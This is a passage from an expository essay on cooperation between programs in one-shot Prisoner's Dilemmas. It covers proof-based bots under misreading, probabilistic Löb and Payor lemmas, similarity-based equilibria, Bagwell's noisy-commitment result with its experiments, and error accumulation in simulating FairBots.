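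The loss can be larger, however, because the opponent's author decides how misprints change what the program does. Suppose, as an illustration not taken from the literature, that a program contains a row of 2,000 letters x. It defects if every letter in the row is an x and cooperates otherwise, so the true text always defects. If a reader misreads each character with probability 0.001, as in the earlier example of text comparison, it misreads at least one letter in the row in 86% of games. In those games DupocBot receives a text that provably cooperates, so it cooperates. The defector earns about 2.6 on average, or slightly less if misprints elsewhere sometimes spoil the program. This is more than the 2 that a cooperator can expect, so two DupocBots are no longer in equilibrium. A row of about 1,100 letters is enough for this. At a tenth of the error rate, a row ten times as long has the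 same effect, provided that DupocBot's limit leaves room for the longer proof. So unless the length of programs is capped, no positive error rate per character is low enough to rule out this kind of exploitation.

DupocBot could require a stronger proof, such as one that every text within ten misprints of its copy of the opponent's program cooperates. By soundness, such a proof would guarantee that the real opponent cooperates whenever the reader made ten errors or fewer. But DupocBot itself would fail this test, because changing the C in its instruction "return C" turns it into a defector. Players who wanted to cooperate would have to write programs that still cooperate after any ten misprints, and neither LaVictoire and colleagues' programs nor Critch's have this redundancy.

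Even when DupocBot reads its opponent accurately, it can end up cooperating alone, because it proves that the opponent cooperates on receiving DupocBot's exact text, while the real opponent acts on whatever copy it received. Suppose two DupocBots each have 1,000 characters, of which 100 affect what the program does, and any misprint among those 100 prevents a proof. At an error rate of 0.001 per character, each program finds its proof in 90% of games, and in 17% of games exactly one of them does and cooperates alone. Each earns 1.81 on average. Two exact-match programs of the same length earn 0.74, so ignoring irrelevant characters recovers most of the loss, but a program that never cooperates without a valid proof still gets −1 in some games. Duclaux and colleagues note a similar loss of protection in a version of DupocBot that receives only a belief about its opponent.

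### Replacing proof with high probability

A natural response is to let programs act on statements that are probably true. Critch and colleagues take a step in this direction with a program that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two copies of the program both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.9, each earns 1.8 on average. The randomness comes from the programs' own choices, and each program still reads the other's text exactly and proves a statement about it with certainty. The theorem therefore does not show that cooperation can survive between institutions that see each other imperfectly, as Critch and colleagues suggest it might.

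Replacing proof itself is harder. Abram Demski writes in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* that Löb's theorem is known to fail when probabilistic belief replaces proof. Step 3 of the argument above illustrates the difficulty because it combines two statements to reach a third. If each of the two has probability 0.9, the third may have a probability of only 0.8, and a program that requires 0.9 would not act on it.

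Demski's alternative starts from Payor's lemma, a simpler relative of Löb's theorem that Critch had proposed as another basis for cooperation. Let T be the statement "if J has a proof, then J", where J again says that both programs cooperate. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof of T, which is a weaker requirement than a proof of J. If J has a proof, then so does T, because T follows from J. The programs would then find the proof of T and cooperate, which would make J true. This reasoning is itself a proof of T, so the programs find it and cooperate. The argument needs no self-referential sentence and never combines two uncertain statements.

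In the probabilistic version, "has a proof" becomes "has a probability above p". The argument needs two main assumptions, which appear in the discussion of Yudhister Kumar's *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*. Anything the system proves must have a probability above p, and if the system proves that one statement implies another, the second must have a probability above p whenever the first does. The system must also assign probabilities to statements about those same probabilities, which can easily lead to contradictions. Demski offered a proof but wrote that he had not satisfied himself that the assumptions were reasonable. Kumar places the lemma in a logic that Paul Christiano proposed in 2012, which Kumar describes as consistent. In that logic, a group cooperates when the evidence that it will cooperate exceeds every member's threshold. These are forum posts,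 not refereed results. GreaterWrong's *Payor's Lemma*, a reference entry last edited in May 2026, still describes the benefits for cooperation as conditional on the generalisation working out.

Even a correct lemma would establish only what programs do given their probabilities, not whether those probabilities are accurate. Accurate probabilities could help a great deal. In the example with 2,000 letters, a reader given its own error rate would expect about two misprints in the row. If it saw two stray letters among the x's, it would conclude that the original probably had none and that the program defects. DupocBot cannot use its error rate, because it treats its copy as exact.

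Critch and colleagues hope that their results extend to agents whose beliefs come from machine learning or some other process without formal proofs. They say the argument requires three abilities: representing numbers and computable functions, deriving beliefs from other beliefs, and representing those derivations along with the resources needed to produce them. They regard all three as features of general intelligence, which gives "some reason to expect" that capable agents would behave as the theorems predict. They have not proved this, and they leave a general definition of belief to later work.

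## The case for cooperating on coarse signals

Simulation and proof both start from the full text of the opponent's program, but cooperation may need much less. It requires only a responsiveness of 1/3, and a rough, error-prone sign of the player's disposition can produce that.

### Translucent agents

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that self-interested agents do better if they restrain themselves. He compared a straightforward maximiser, who always takes the action that is best for him and so defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a constrained maximiser, who cooperates with agents he believes share his disposition and defects against the rest. Gauthier assumed that agents are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their disposition better than chance but not perfectly.

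Whether restraint pays depends on three numbers. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for his own kind and cooperates with a defector. With the running payoffs, a constrained maximiser earns 2rp − (1−r)q on average and a straightforward maximiser earns 3rq. Restraint therefore pays when

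p/q > 3/2 + (1−r)/(2r).

If half the population is constrained, the right-hand side is 2, so constrained maximisers must recognise each other more than twice as often as they are exploited by a defector. Fairly poor judgement is enough. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.4, constrained maximisers earn 0.7 and straightforward ones 0.6. If q rises to 0.5, constrained maximisers earn only 0.65 and straightforward ones 0.75. The required ratio falls to 1.5 when everybody is constrained and rises to 6 when only one agent in ten is, so a few constrained maximisers among defectors need much more accurate judgement.

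In an earlier essay, Gauthier argued that a constrained maximiser comes out ahead simply because he has some chance of making and keeping an agreement, while a straightforward maximiser has none. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) corrects this argument by requiring that chance to be large enough to outweigh the expected losses from exploitation. Converted to the running payoffs, the article's condition is that the probability of detecting a straightforward maximiser must be above 1/3. The article adds that agents need common knowledge of how well each of them detects dispositions, a stronger assumption than Gauthier acknowledged.

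Critics have also asked how an agent could bind itself to a disposition. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, calls constrained maximisation unrealistic, mainly because Gauthier does not explain how agents come to internalise it. Submitted programs avoid this objection because they are binding, but they still have to recognise each other's dispositions.

### Recognising one's own strategy

Gauthier took the share of constrained maximisers as given. Levine and Pesendorfer (1999), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, asked which strategies would spread. In their model, each player uses one rule of thumb in many different encounters, so a partner can pick up signs of the rule from the player's other dealings or manner. They borrow the economist Robert Frank's example of a person who blushes when lying, which reveals a dislike of dishonesty.

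One player at a time reconsiders his strategy. He usually adopts the most successful strategy in use, occasionally copies another player regardless of how well that player is doing, and very rarely tries a strategy that nobody is using. Under these rules, a strategy becomes the only long-run outcome if it does better than each rival whenever the population uses only those two strategies and at least half the players use it. If players can tell without error whether a partner uses the same strategy, the population ends up cooperating fully.

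With noisy recognition, each player sees a signal that has probability p if the two strategies are the same and q if they differ. The strategy that prevails responds to each signal with the action that maximises

(p − q) × benefit to the partner − (p + q) × cost to the player.

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, this means cooperating on any signal for which p is more than twice q. This threshold is Gauthier's ratio for a population split in half, and it arises because a strategy must do at least as well as a rival when half the population uses that rival.

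Suppose the signal is either "same" or "different" and is correct with probability s in both cases. When s is above 2/3, the long-run strategy cooperates on "same", and each player earns 2s, or 1.8 at s = 0.9. The loss is proportional to the error rate until s reaches 2/3, where cooperation collapses. Cooperating on "same" is still an equilibrium down to s = 0.6, because a player who always defects against it earns 3(1−s), which exceeds 2s only when s is below 0.6. Between 0.6 and 2/3, cooperation could sustain itself, but imitation leads the population away from it.

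Coarse signals can also do harm. Levine and Pesendorfer add a hostile action that lowers both the player's and the partner's payoffs. For some levels of accuracy, players in the long run do nothing for partners who look the same and are hostile to those who look different. Since everyone uses the same strategy, all the hostility comes from misreading, and everyone is worse off than without the signal. Block and Levine later extended self-recognition to repeated games.

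An occasional leak is an even weaker source of information. *Information leakage forces cooperation* (Matsui, 1989) studies a two-person repeated game in which there is some probability that a player learns the other's strategy through espionage. Repeated play can support cooperation without any leak, so this result does not carry over directly to a game played only once.

### A single number for similarity

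*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to programs that play once. Each program receives a single noisy measure of how much the two programs differ and uses it to choose an action. A mediator might supply this number, or the programs might infer it from something like a common code base.

In the main example, a program consists of a threshold. It cooperates if the number it receives is at or below the threshold and defects otherwise. The number is the distance between the two programs' thresholds plus a random error, which is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent for each program. If both players submit a threshold of 1, the distance is 0 and the error never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate.

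Suppose one player lowers the threshold by a small δ. The distance becomes δ, so the opponent's program cooperates with probability 1 − δ. The player's own program cooperates with probability 1 − 2δ, because its threshold is lower by δ and the number it reads is higher by δ. The opponent's cooperation falls half as fast as the player's own, so responsiveness is 1/2. This exceeds 1/3, so the player loses more (3δ) than it saves (2δ). The table shows the player's payoff at different thresholds against an opponent with a threshold of 1.

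| Player's threshold | Chance that the player cooperates | Chance that the opponent cooperates | Player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with uniform noise and a benefit of at least twice the cost, this game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, both thresholds are 0 or lower and the programs always defect. In the other, both players submit the same threshold, which can be any value above 0 up to the largest possible error. With the running payoffs and errors of up to 1, a shared threshold of 0.5 gives each player a payoff of 1, so players can settle on partial as well as full cooperation.

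The size of the noise makes no difference to the payoffs players can get, because they can respond to errors ten times as large by submitting thresholds ten times as high. But raising the thresholds also moves a cooperative program ten times further from one that always defects. Programs that could not spread out in this way would not be protected against larger errors.

The shape of the noise matters more. If errors can be arbitrarily large, full cooperation is impossible, because only a program that ignores the number would always cooperate, and the best reply to that program is to defect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the noise has a single peak, as in a normal distribution, and the benefit is exactly twice the cost, the equilibria are the pairs of equal thresholds at or below the peak. With normal noise, each program then cooperates at most half the time. For the benefit of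 3 in the running payoffs, their method gives equilibria with thresholds up to about 1.7 standard deviations above the peak. At the highest of these thresholds, each program cooperates in about 96% of games and each player earns 1.91.

### Which outcomes a similarity signal supports

Similarity signals can in principle support everything that readable code can. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, which states that any outcome that gives each player at least the individually rational minimum is an equilibrium under some signal. The signal needs only two values, 0 if both players submit the agreed programs and 1 if either submits anything else. Each program punishes the other if the signal is 1.

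The programs in this proof receive very little information, but a mediator has to compare them exactly to produce the signal, so the theorem still depends on exact inspection.

The folk theorem also allows lopsided outcomes, such as one player always cooperating and the other doing so two thirds of the time. A second theorem rules these out under some conditions. The game must be symmetric, and each player's action must add a fixed amount to each payoff regardless of what the other does, as in the running dilemma. The signal must treat the players alike and tend to be lowest between copies. It must also let a player act however it likes while appearing as different as possible from the opponent. Under these conditions, both players earn the same in any equilibrium where no other equilibrium would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In the central case of the proof,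 a player who earns less than the opponent could do better by submitting a copy of the opponent's program.

Equal treatment is essential to this result. Suppose copies always recognise each other, except that the second player's program mistakes a copy for a stranger 10% of the time. The second player then defects in those games and earns 2.1, while the first earns only 1.7 despite having better information. Neither gains by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would defect against it.

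### Learning to use the signal

An equilibrium may exist even if no ordinary learning process finds it. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with a more complicated dilemma, in which cooperating and defecting are each a function from ten inputs to three outputs. A player can choose either function, something between them, or something unlike both. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. In terms of the running example, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 5, so a responsiveness of only 1/5 is enough for cooperation.

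Each player was a small neural network with about 9,000 parameters. It received the ten inputs and a noisy measure of how differently the two networks behave. The networks took turns making small adjustments to improve their payoffs against each other, for 1,000 rounds of up to 1,000 adjustments each.

Networks that started from random parameters generally ended in mutual defection. In all 26 runs at least one player earned less than −5, and the average payoff was −5.26. This happened because a network gains from cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent already does the same. Against an opponent that ignores the signal, defecting is best, so neither network gains by starting to use it.

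The researchers then pretrained each network separately for 100 steps to do well both against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. Each network learned to cooperate when the measured difference was small and to move towards defection as the difference grew. After this, the networks trained against each other, and 26 of 28 runs settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, consistent with the theorem on equal payoffs.

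The networks cooperated almost fully after the preliminary training and lost part of that cooperation once they began to pursue their own payoffs, so some established cooperation can survive self-interested learning. Oesterheld and colleagues also tried a method called LOLA, in which each learner accounts for how its own changes will affect the opponent's next adjustment. It found cooperation from a random start, but unreliably. Only two of 128 combinations of settings kept some cooperation through later self-interested training in at least three of five runs. In 20 further runs each, these two succeeded 12 or 13 times, with average payoffs of about −4.3 in the successful runs.

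To check whether the cooperative outcomes were equilibria, the researchers made 10,000 small random changes to each network. In all but one of the successful runs, no change raised the network's payoff. This rules out most small improvements but not a deliberately designed defector. The signal compared the networks at 50 test points, each pairing one set of inputs with one reading of the signal. In principle, a network could cooperate at exactly those points and defect on the same inputs at other readings.

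### A partner's record

Past behaviour is another coarse signal. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2015) consider a large population whose members meet at random and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once per meeting. Before playing, each sees a few of the partner's earlier games with others. Players sometimes make mistakes, and a few follow arbitrary strategies. Heller and Mohlin ask when cooperation is evolutionarily stable, meaning that any sufficiently small group that adopts a different strategy does worse than everybody else.

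Suppose players see only their partner's past actions, and usually at least two of them. Cooperation is then stable when defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator, and unstable when it gains less. This is because future partners will see only that a player defected, not whether the victim deserved it. Defecting therefore does the same damage to a player's reputation whoever the partner is, so a player will punish a bad record only if defecting gains more against someone likely to defect. In the running game, defecting gains exactly 1 against either kind of partner, so the game lies on the border between the two results.

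Suppose instead that players see only whether each of the partner's past games ended in mutual cooperation, much as a complaint on a trading website may show that a deal went wrong but not whose fault it was. Cooperation is then stable if a lone defector gains less than half of what the partner loses. In the running game, the gain is 1 and the loss is 3, so the condition holds. If the gain were more than half the loss, players would have to punish each failed game more than half the time to deter defection. Since each failure appears on both players' records, it would cause at least one more on average, and defection would spread through the population.

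If players see only whether the partner was the sole defector, cooperation is stable in every Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff. If they see both players' actions in full, cooperation fails in games where the temptation is above one half, and in the others it depends on the kinds of mistakes people make. A designer who wanted cooperation would therefore choose the coarser record, although universal defection remains stable under every kind of record.

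A record is hard to fake because a player has to cooperate in real games to earn it. But it predicts the next game only if the player's strategy stays the same, as Heller and Mohlin assume. A program written for a single game has no record.

### Faked signals

The obvious objection to all these signals is that a defector will imitate the sign of a cooperator. This objection is correct when the sign is independent of the program's behaviour. Suppose each program displays a label chosen by its author and responds to the other program's label. A defector can display any label, so both programs always defect in every equilibrium, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out. In simulated populations, cooperation can persist for a while by moving to a new label each time defectors take over the current one.

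Levine and Pesendorfer reach the same conclusion in their model. They add a strategy that can pass for any other, always takes the action that gives up the least payoff, and gets no information about its partners. Cooperation then disappears in the long run, even though every other strategy still always recognises its own kind.

Unlike a label, the similarity signal measures the program's policy, so a player who lowers the threshold to defect more often also raises the number the opponent sees. How well this works depends on which readings the measure covers. Oesterheld and colleagues consider policies whose chance of cooperating falls steadily from 1 as the signal rises, with a signal that averages the difference between two policies over a range of possible readings. A deviator can concentrate its defections on the readings that occur, and averaging over the other readings then makes the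 defections less visible. For example, with the running payoffs, errors of up to 0.1 and an average over readings from 0 to 1, these policies can cooperate at most 75% of the time in equilibrium, which gives each player 1.5. If the average covers readings from 0 to 2, defection is half as visible, and no policy of this kind meets the equilibrium condition. The general question of which partial views hide a deviation concerns transparency maps, the rules that determine what each program sees of the other.

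Cooperation can survive some forgery. In a variant of the threshold example, Oesterheld and colleagues let each player try to force the opponent's reading to 0. The attempt succeeds with probability m. If it fails, the opponent sees the normal reading and doesn't learn of the attempt. Two programs with thresholds of 1 still earn 2 each, while a program that always defects against one of them earns 3 if its forgery succeeds and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3m. Lowering the threshold slightly still doesn't help. A successful forgery hides the change, but if the opponent is forging too, forgery also makes the player's own program more likely to cooperate. Full cooperation therefore remains an equilibrium as long as m is at most 2/3.

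This limit comes from a direct calculation with the running payoffs. The paper's proposition requires only that the benefit times 1 − m, the chance of a normal reading, be at least 0. That condition is always true and is probably a misprint. For full cooperation at a cost of 1, the product must be at least 1.

Cooperation between the two programs thus remains an equilibrium when forgery succeeds 60% of the time, but at 70% a defector gets 2.1 and the equilibrium ends. Signals of a common origin may be too easy to forge to stay within this limit. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that agents could cooperate if they can tell that similar learning procedures produced their policies. But a player could retrain a policy with the right origin to defect, and a signal that reported only the original procedure would not change.

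## The case that a small observation error can destroy cooperation

Programs that cooperate on coarse signals tolerate much error, because each one acts on its reading even when the reading is implausible. The economic theory of commitment gives reason to doubt that players who choose their own replies would tolerate as much. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the first mover loses its advantage if the second player sees its move with even a slight error.

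### Bagwell's example

Bagwell illustrated the result with a simplified contest between two firms, a leader and a follower. Savani and von Stengel (2014), in *Game Theory Explorer*, work through the same example with an error rate of 1%. Call the leader's moves "expand" and "hold", and the follower's "yield" and "resist". The payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first:

| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
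|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader holds** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Expanding lowers the leader's payoff by 1 whatever the follower does, and the leader gains 2 if the follower yields. Expanding is therefore worthwhile only if the follower's responsiveness is at least 1/2. The follower's best reply is to yield to a leader who expands and to resist one who holds.

If both firms move at the same time, the leader holds, the follower resists, and each earns 4. If the follower sees the leader's move without error, the leader can expand, the follower yields, and the leader earns 5. Now suppose the follower misreads the move 1% of the time.

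1. Suppose the leader expands for certain, and the follower plans to yield if she reads "expand" and resist if she reads "hold".
2. In equilibrium the follower's beliefs about the leader's strategy are correct. If she reads "hold", she concludes that the reading is an error and yields anyway, because yielding to a leader who expands earns her 2 and resisting earns her 1.
3. The follower therefore yields whatever she reads. The leader then does better by holding, which earns 6 instead of 5, so the commitment to expand is not an equilibrium.
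4. Suppose instead that the leader holds for certain. The follower now treats a reading of "expand" as the error and always resists. The leader would get only 3 by expanding, so he continues to hold, and both earn 4.

The last case is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomisation. The argument holds for any error rate above 0, so the leader's payoff falls from 5 to 4 even when the signal is wrong only 1% of the time and the follower gains only 0.01 on average by ignoring it.

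*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) states the general result that if the follower has a single best reply to each move, the pure equilibria with a noisy signal are exactly those of the game in which both players move at once. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) points out that Bagwell also assumed that any move can produce any reading. Without this assumption, some readings would prove that the leader had deviated, and the follower could not dismiss them as errors.

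### The mixed equilibrium

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on excluding randomised strategies. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the commitment outcome when the error is small.

At an error rate of 1%, the leader in this equilibrium expands 99% of the time and holds 1% of the time. A reading of "hold" is therefore equally likely to be right or wrong, and after it the follower earns 2.5 on average whether she yields or resists. She yields with probability 24/49 after reading "hold" and always yields after reading "expand". This makes her responsiveness exactly 1/2, so the leader is indifferent between his moves too. On average, the leader earns 4.99 and the follower 2.01.

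Huck and Müller give the equilibrium probabilities for any error rate η, from which the leader's payoff works out at

5 − η/(1 − 2η).

The leader earns about 4.88 at an error rate of 10% and 4.5 at 25%. Above 25%, the follower's responsiveness would be below 1/2 even if she always acted on the signal, so the equilibrium disappears and the leader's payoff drops to 4. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, confirmed this limit by computing the equilibria at every accuracy from 1% to 99%. Commitment therefore degrades gracefully up to an error rate of 25% in this equilibrium, whereas in the pure one it collapses at once. (A second mixed equilibrium, in which the leader rarely expands, gives him little more than 4.)

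*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the positive result to any number of players. Unless the payoffs coincide in special ways, equilibria with small noise approximate at least one subgame-perfect outcome (one that relies on no threat a player would refuse to carry out) of the game without noise. Results are less uniform for other forms of imperfect observation. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that when a follower has limited observations of the leader's commitment, the commitment can lose all its value in some two-by-two games and become more valuable in others.

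### Which equilibrium players reach

Each player in the mixed equilibrium is indifferent between the moves they mix, so neither has a reason to prefer the required proportions to any others. Van Damme and Hurkens argued that rational players would nevertheless settle on this equilibrium. They combined two theories of how players choose among equilibria, one by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten and the other by Harsanyi alone, and found that the combination selects the equilibrium whose outcome is close to the commitment outcome.

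Schlag and Oechsler (1997), in *Loss of Commitment?*, compared several processes of evolution and learning in Bagwell's example. Only one, in which players continuously adjust towards their best reply, always led to commitment. Under all the others, play could settle on the outcome without commitment, and in typical cases this was the only long-run outcome, even as the noise approached zero.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer object to both sides' assumption that the follower knows the leader's strategy for certain. In practice she may doubt the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs, in which case a signal about the leader's move is useful to her. They cite a 1999 result by Maggi, who restored commitment in pure strategies by giving the leader private information.

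The following calculation of how much doubt this requires uses Bagwell's payoffs but does not come from the literature. Suppose the leader makes the opposite of the intended move with probability τ. If τ is greater than the error rate η, a surprising reading is more likely to be true than false, so the follower does best to act on every reading. If η is also below 25%, the leader intends to expand, and the equilibrium without commitment disappears. If τ is smaller than η, the follower ignores surprising readings and Bagwell's argument applies again. Slight doubt is therefore enough only if it exceeds the error in the signal.

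### Experiments with noisy commitment

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction in early 1998 at Humboldt University in Berlin, in a game with the same incentives as his. In the three main sessions, 120 economics students played five rounds each, with 40 students at each error rate (0, 1% and 10%). They kept their roles throughout and never met the same opponent twice. When there was noise, the leader put a sticker showing the chosen move inside an envelope, and a draw from 100 numbered chips determined whether the experimenters wrote the true move or the opposite one on the outside. The follower replied before opening the envelope. Another 22 students later played ten rounds at the 10% error rate.

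The table shows how many leaders made the commitment move:

| Error rate | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Noise of 10% discouraged inexperienced leaders from committing, as Bagwell's argument would suggest, but most leaders committed once they gained experience. Without noise, leaders showed no such progress, which Huck and Müller attribute partly to boredom. The 2000 version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability* covers four signal qualities and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

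Followers mostly treated the reading as the leader's actual move. When they read that the leader had committed, they yielded in all but 16 of about 210 cases. Huck and Müller could not reject the hypothesis that experienced players had reached the mixed equilibrium, although they had few observations of followers who read that the leader had not committed.

Pooling all rounds suggests a simpler explanation. By a count from the paper's tables, followers yielded after 22% of "hold" readings at the 1% error rate and 12% at the 10% rate, whereas the mixed equilibrium predicts 49% and 37.5%. Allowing for misreading, followers' responsiveness was about 0.67 and 0.65 at the two rates. Both figures are well above the required 1/2, so leaders were better off committing and had no reason to randomise. Followers also had good reason to trust the signal, because the share of leaders who held exceeded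 the error rate in 19 of the 20 noisy rounds.

Missing information does less damage than false information. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse a similar game in which the follower sees the move exactly with probability p and otherwise knows that she has seen nothing. If p is at least 3/4, the leader commits in a pure equilibrium, because a follower who sees the leader deviate knows that the deviation is real. Güth, Müller and Spiegel (2006), in *Noisy leadership*, tested this kind of observation failure in duopoly experiments. Leaders gained more from moving first when followers were more likely to see their moves, though less than the theory predicts.

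Commitment can also lose its value when the second player must pay to see the first player's move. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, showed that in many standard games even a small charge reduces payoffs to those of a game without observation. The value of commitment returns if players are only boundedly rational. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, which Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer summarise, first players kept their advantage when the charge was low and lost it when the charge was high. The form of the charge also matters. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the second player pay for a more or less precise signal and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

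### Replies fixed in advance

Bagwell's argument applies only if the follower is free to ignore what she reads. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer conclude that commitment keeps its value if the follower gains from the information or must take it into account. A submitted program must take its reading into account, because it carries out the reply in its text even when its author would consider the reading an obvious mistake.

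The following comparison is an original calculation for the Prisoner's Dilemma with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. Player 1 chooses a move, and player 2 receives a single reading of it that is wrong with probability η.

Suppose first that player 2 has submitted a program that copies the reading, and that player 1 knows this. The program cooperates with probability 1 − η if player 1 cooperates and η if player 1 defects, so its responsiveness is 1 − 2η. Player 1 earns 2 − 3η by cooperating and 3η by defecting, so cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when η is at most 1/3. With η = 0.1, player 1 earns 1.7 by cooperating and 0.3 by defecting. Player 2 earns 2.1 when player 1 cooperates, slightly more than the 2 from mutual cooperation, because the program sometimes defects by mistake.

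Now suppose player 2 chooses a move after seeing the reading. Defection is dominant, so player 2 defects after either reading. Player 1 therefore defects too, and both earn 0.

The error does no harm in this second case, since both players would also earn 0 with perfect observation. Bagwell's follower fails to punish a deviation because she does not believe it happened, whereas Player 2 fails to reward cooperation because defecting always earns more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat to defect is credible without commitment, but the promise to cooperate is not. Commitment would also benefit Player 2 but not Bagwell's follower. The follower earns 4 when the leader cannot influence her and only about 2 when he can, while Player 2 earns 0 without commitment and at least 2 with the copying program.

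Deciding on a reply in advance is not sufficient by itself. Bagwell's follower could write down her replies to both readings before the leader moved, and the analysis would be unchanged, because Savani and von Stengel's calculation already treats each complete plan as a single choice. The plan also has to affect what the other player does. If player 1 cooperated without being able to tell which program player 2 had submitted, player 2 would submit one that always defects and earn 3. Cooperation under noise therefore depends on a reply that is fixed in advance and that the other side knows to be fixed. (Whether each side also knows that the other knows this is a separate difficulty.)

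Bagwell's argument applies again if player 1 is a person who reads player 2's program imperfectly and then decides what to do. Suppose player 2 submits either a program that copies player 1's actual move without error or one that always defects, and player 1 receives a report of which program it is that has a 1% chance of being wrong. If player 2 were certain to submit the copying program, player 1 would cooperate whatever the report, so player 2 would switch to the defector. The only pure equilibrium is mutual defection. There is again a mixed equilibrium close to cooperation, in which player 2 submits the copying program 98% of the time, and player 1 cooperates after every report of the copying program and after 66% of reports of the defector. Player 1 then earns 1.94 and player 2 earns 1.99.

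The problem partly remains even when both players submit programs. If both programs copy noisy readings of what the other will do, each sometimes defects by mistake. When responsiveness is above 1/3, these defections lower a player's payoff on balance, so the player would do better to submit a program that always cooperates. The opponent could then switch to defection and get a payoff of 3. One solution, as in Bagwell's mixed equilibrium, is to respond just strongly enough to make the other player indifferent. Here that means forgiving enough defections to lower responsiveness to exactly 1/3.

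The threshold programs that Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied do not need this adjustment, because two programs with a threshold of 1 never punish each other by mistake. A player also would not gain by making one of them more forgiving, because the change would affect the similarity signal and the opponent would cooperate less often.

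## Whether errors accumulate when programs simulate each other

An ε-grounded FairBot that misreads one simulated action in a hundred can defect by mistake in more than one game in a hundred when it plays another FairBot. The action it reads is a copy of an action that another run has read, and so on down the chain. With ε = 0.01, a chain contains 99 readings on average, and a mistake in any of them can change the final move.

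The calculations below are original, because the literature on program games mostly treats simulation as free of error. Cooper and colleagues assume that programs observe simulated actions correctly, and Duclaux and colleagues concentrate on proof-based programs in their work on partial transparency. Suppose each run that simulates another gets the wrong action, defection for cooperation or the reverse, with probability η, independently of all other runs. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, make the same assumption about players who watch other people's games.

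### A chain of copies

The last run in a chain cooperates outright, and each run above it copies what it reads. A misreading turns cooperation into defection, and a second misreading turns it back, so the real program cooperates if the chain contains an even number of mistakes. After n readings, the probability of this is

1/2 + (1 − 2η)ⁿ/2.

With η = 0.01, it is 92% after 9 readings and 57% after 99. After many hundreds of readings, it is close to 50%, so the final move is almost independent of how the chain began.

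The number of readings is random, with mean (1−ε)/ε. There is a shorter way to average over it than summing the series. Let p be the probability that a FairBot cooperates with another FairBot. It cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates a program that itself cooperates with probability p, and reads cooperation with probability (1−η)p + η(1−p). Therefore

p = ε + (1−ε)[η + (1−2η)p],

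which gives

p = (ε + η(1−ε)) / (ε + 2η(1−ε)).

Each player earns 2p on average. The table gives the results for η = 0.01, along with the payoff to a player who switches to a program that always cooperates.

| ε | Average number of readings | Chance that each program cooperates | Payoff to each FairBot | Payoff from always cooperating with a FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 1.99 |
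| 0.1 | 9 | 0.92 | 1.85 | 1.97 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 1.97 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.52 | 1.05 | 1.97 |

The loss depends on the expected number of misreadings in a chain, x = η(1−ε)/ε, which is close to η/ε when ε is small. The probability of defecting by mistake is x/(1 + 2x). To keep this probability below 5%, a FairBot with ε = 0.1 needs an error rate η of about 0.6% or less, and one with ε = 0.01 needs about 0.06% or less. The small values of ε that suit error-free simulation therefore give the worst results when programs misread each other.

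For any fixed ε, the payoff still degrades gracefully in the sense defined earlier, because the loss is at most 2(1−ε)/ε times the error rate. But that multiplier grows as ε shrinks, from 18 at ε = 0.1 to 1,998 at ε = 0.001.

Programs that act on a whole simulated history can do even worse. Suppose a program uses the time-step construction with grim trigger, stores each simulated action once, and may misread the action when storing it. It cooperates only if it has read both players' actions correctly at every earlier step. With ε and η both at 0.01, the probability of this is 34%, about half the figure for FairBot, because a second mistake can no longer cancel the first.

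### Copying is no longer the best reply

The last column of the table shows a more serious problem than the lower payoffs. At every ε listed, a player earns more against a noisy FairBot by always cooperating than by submitting a FairBot, so two FairBots are not an equilibrium. The gain is 0.13 at ε = 0.1 and 0.92 at ε = 0.001.

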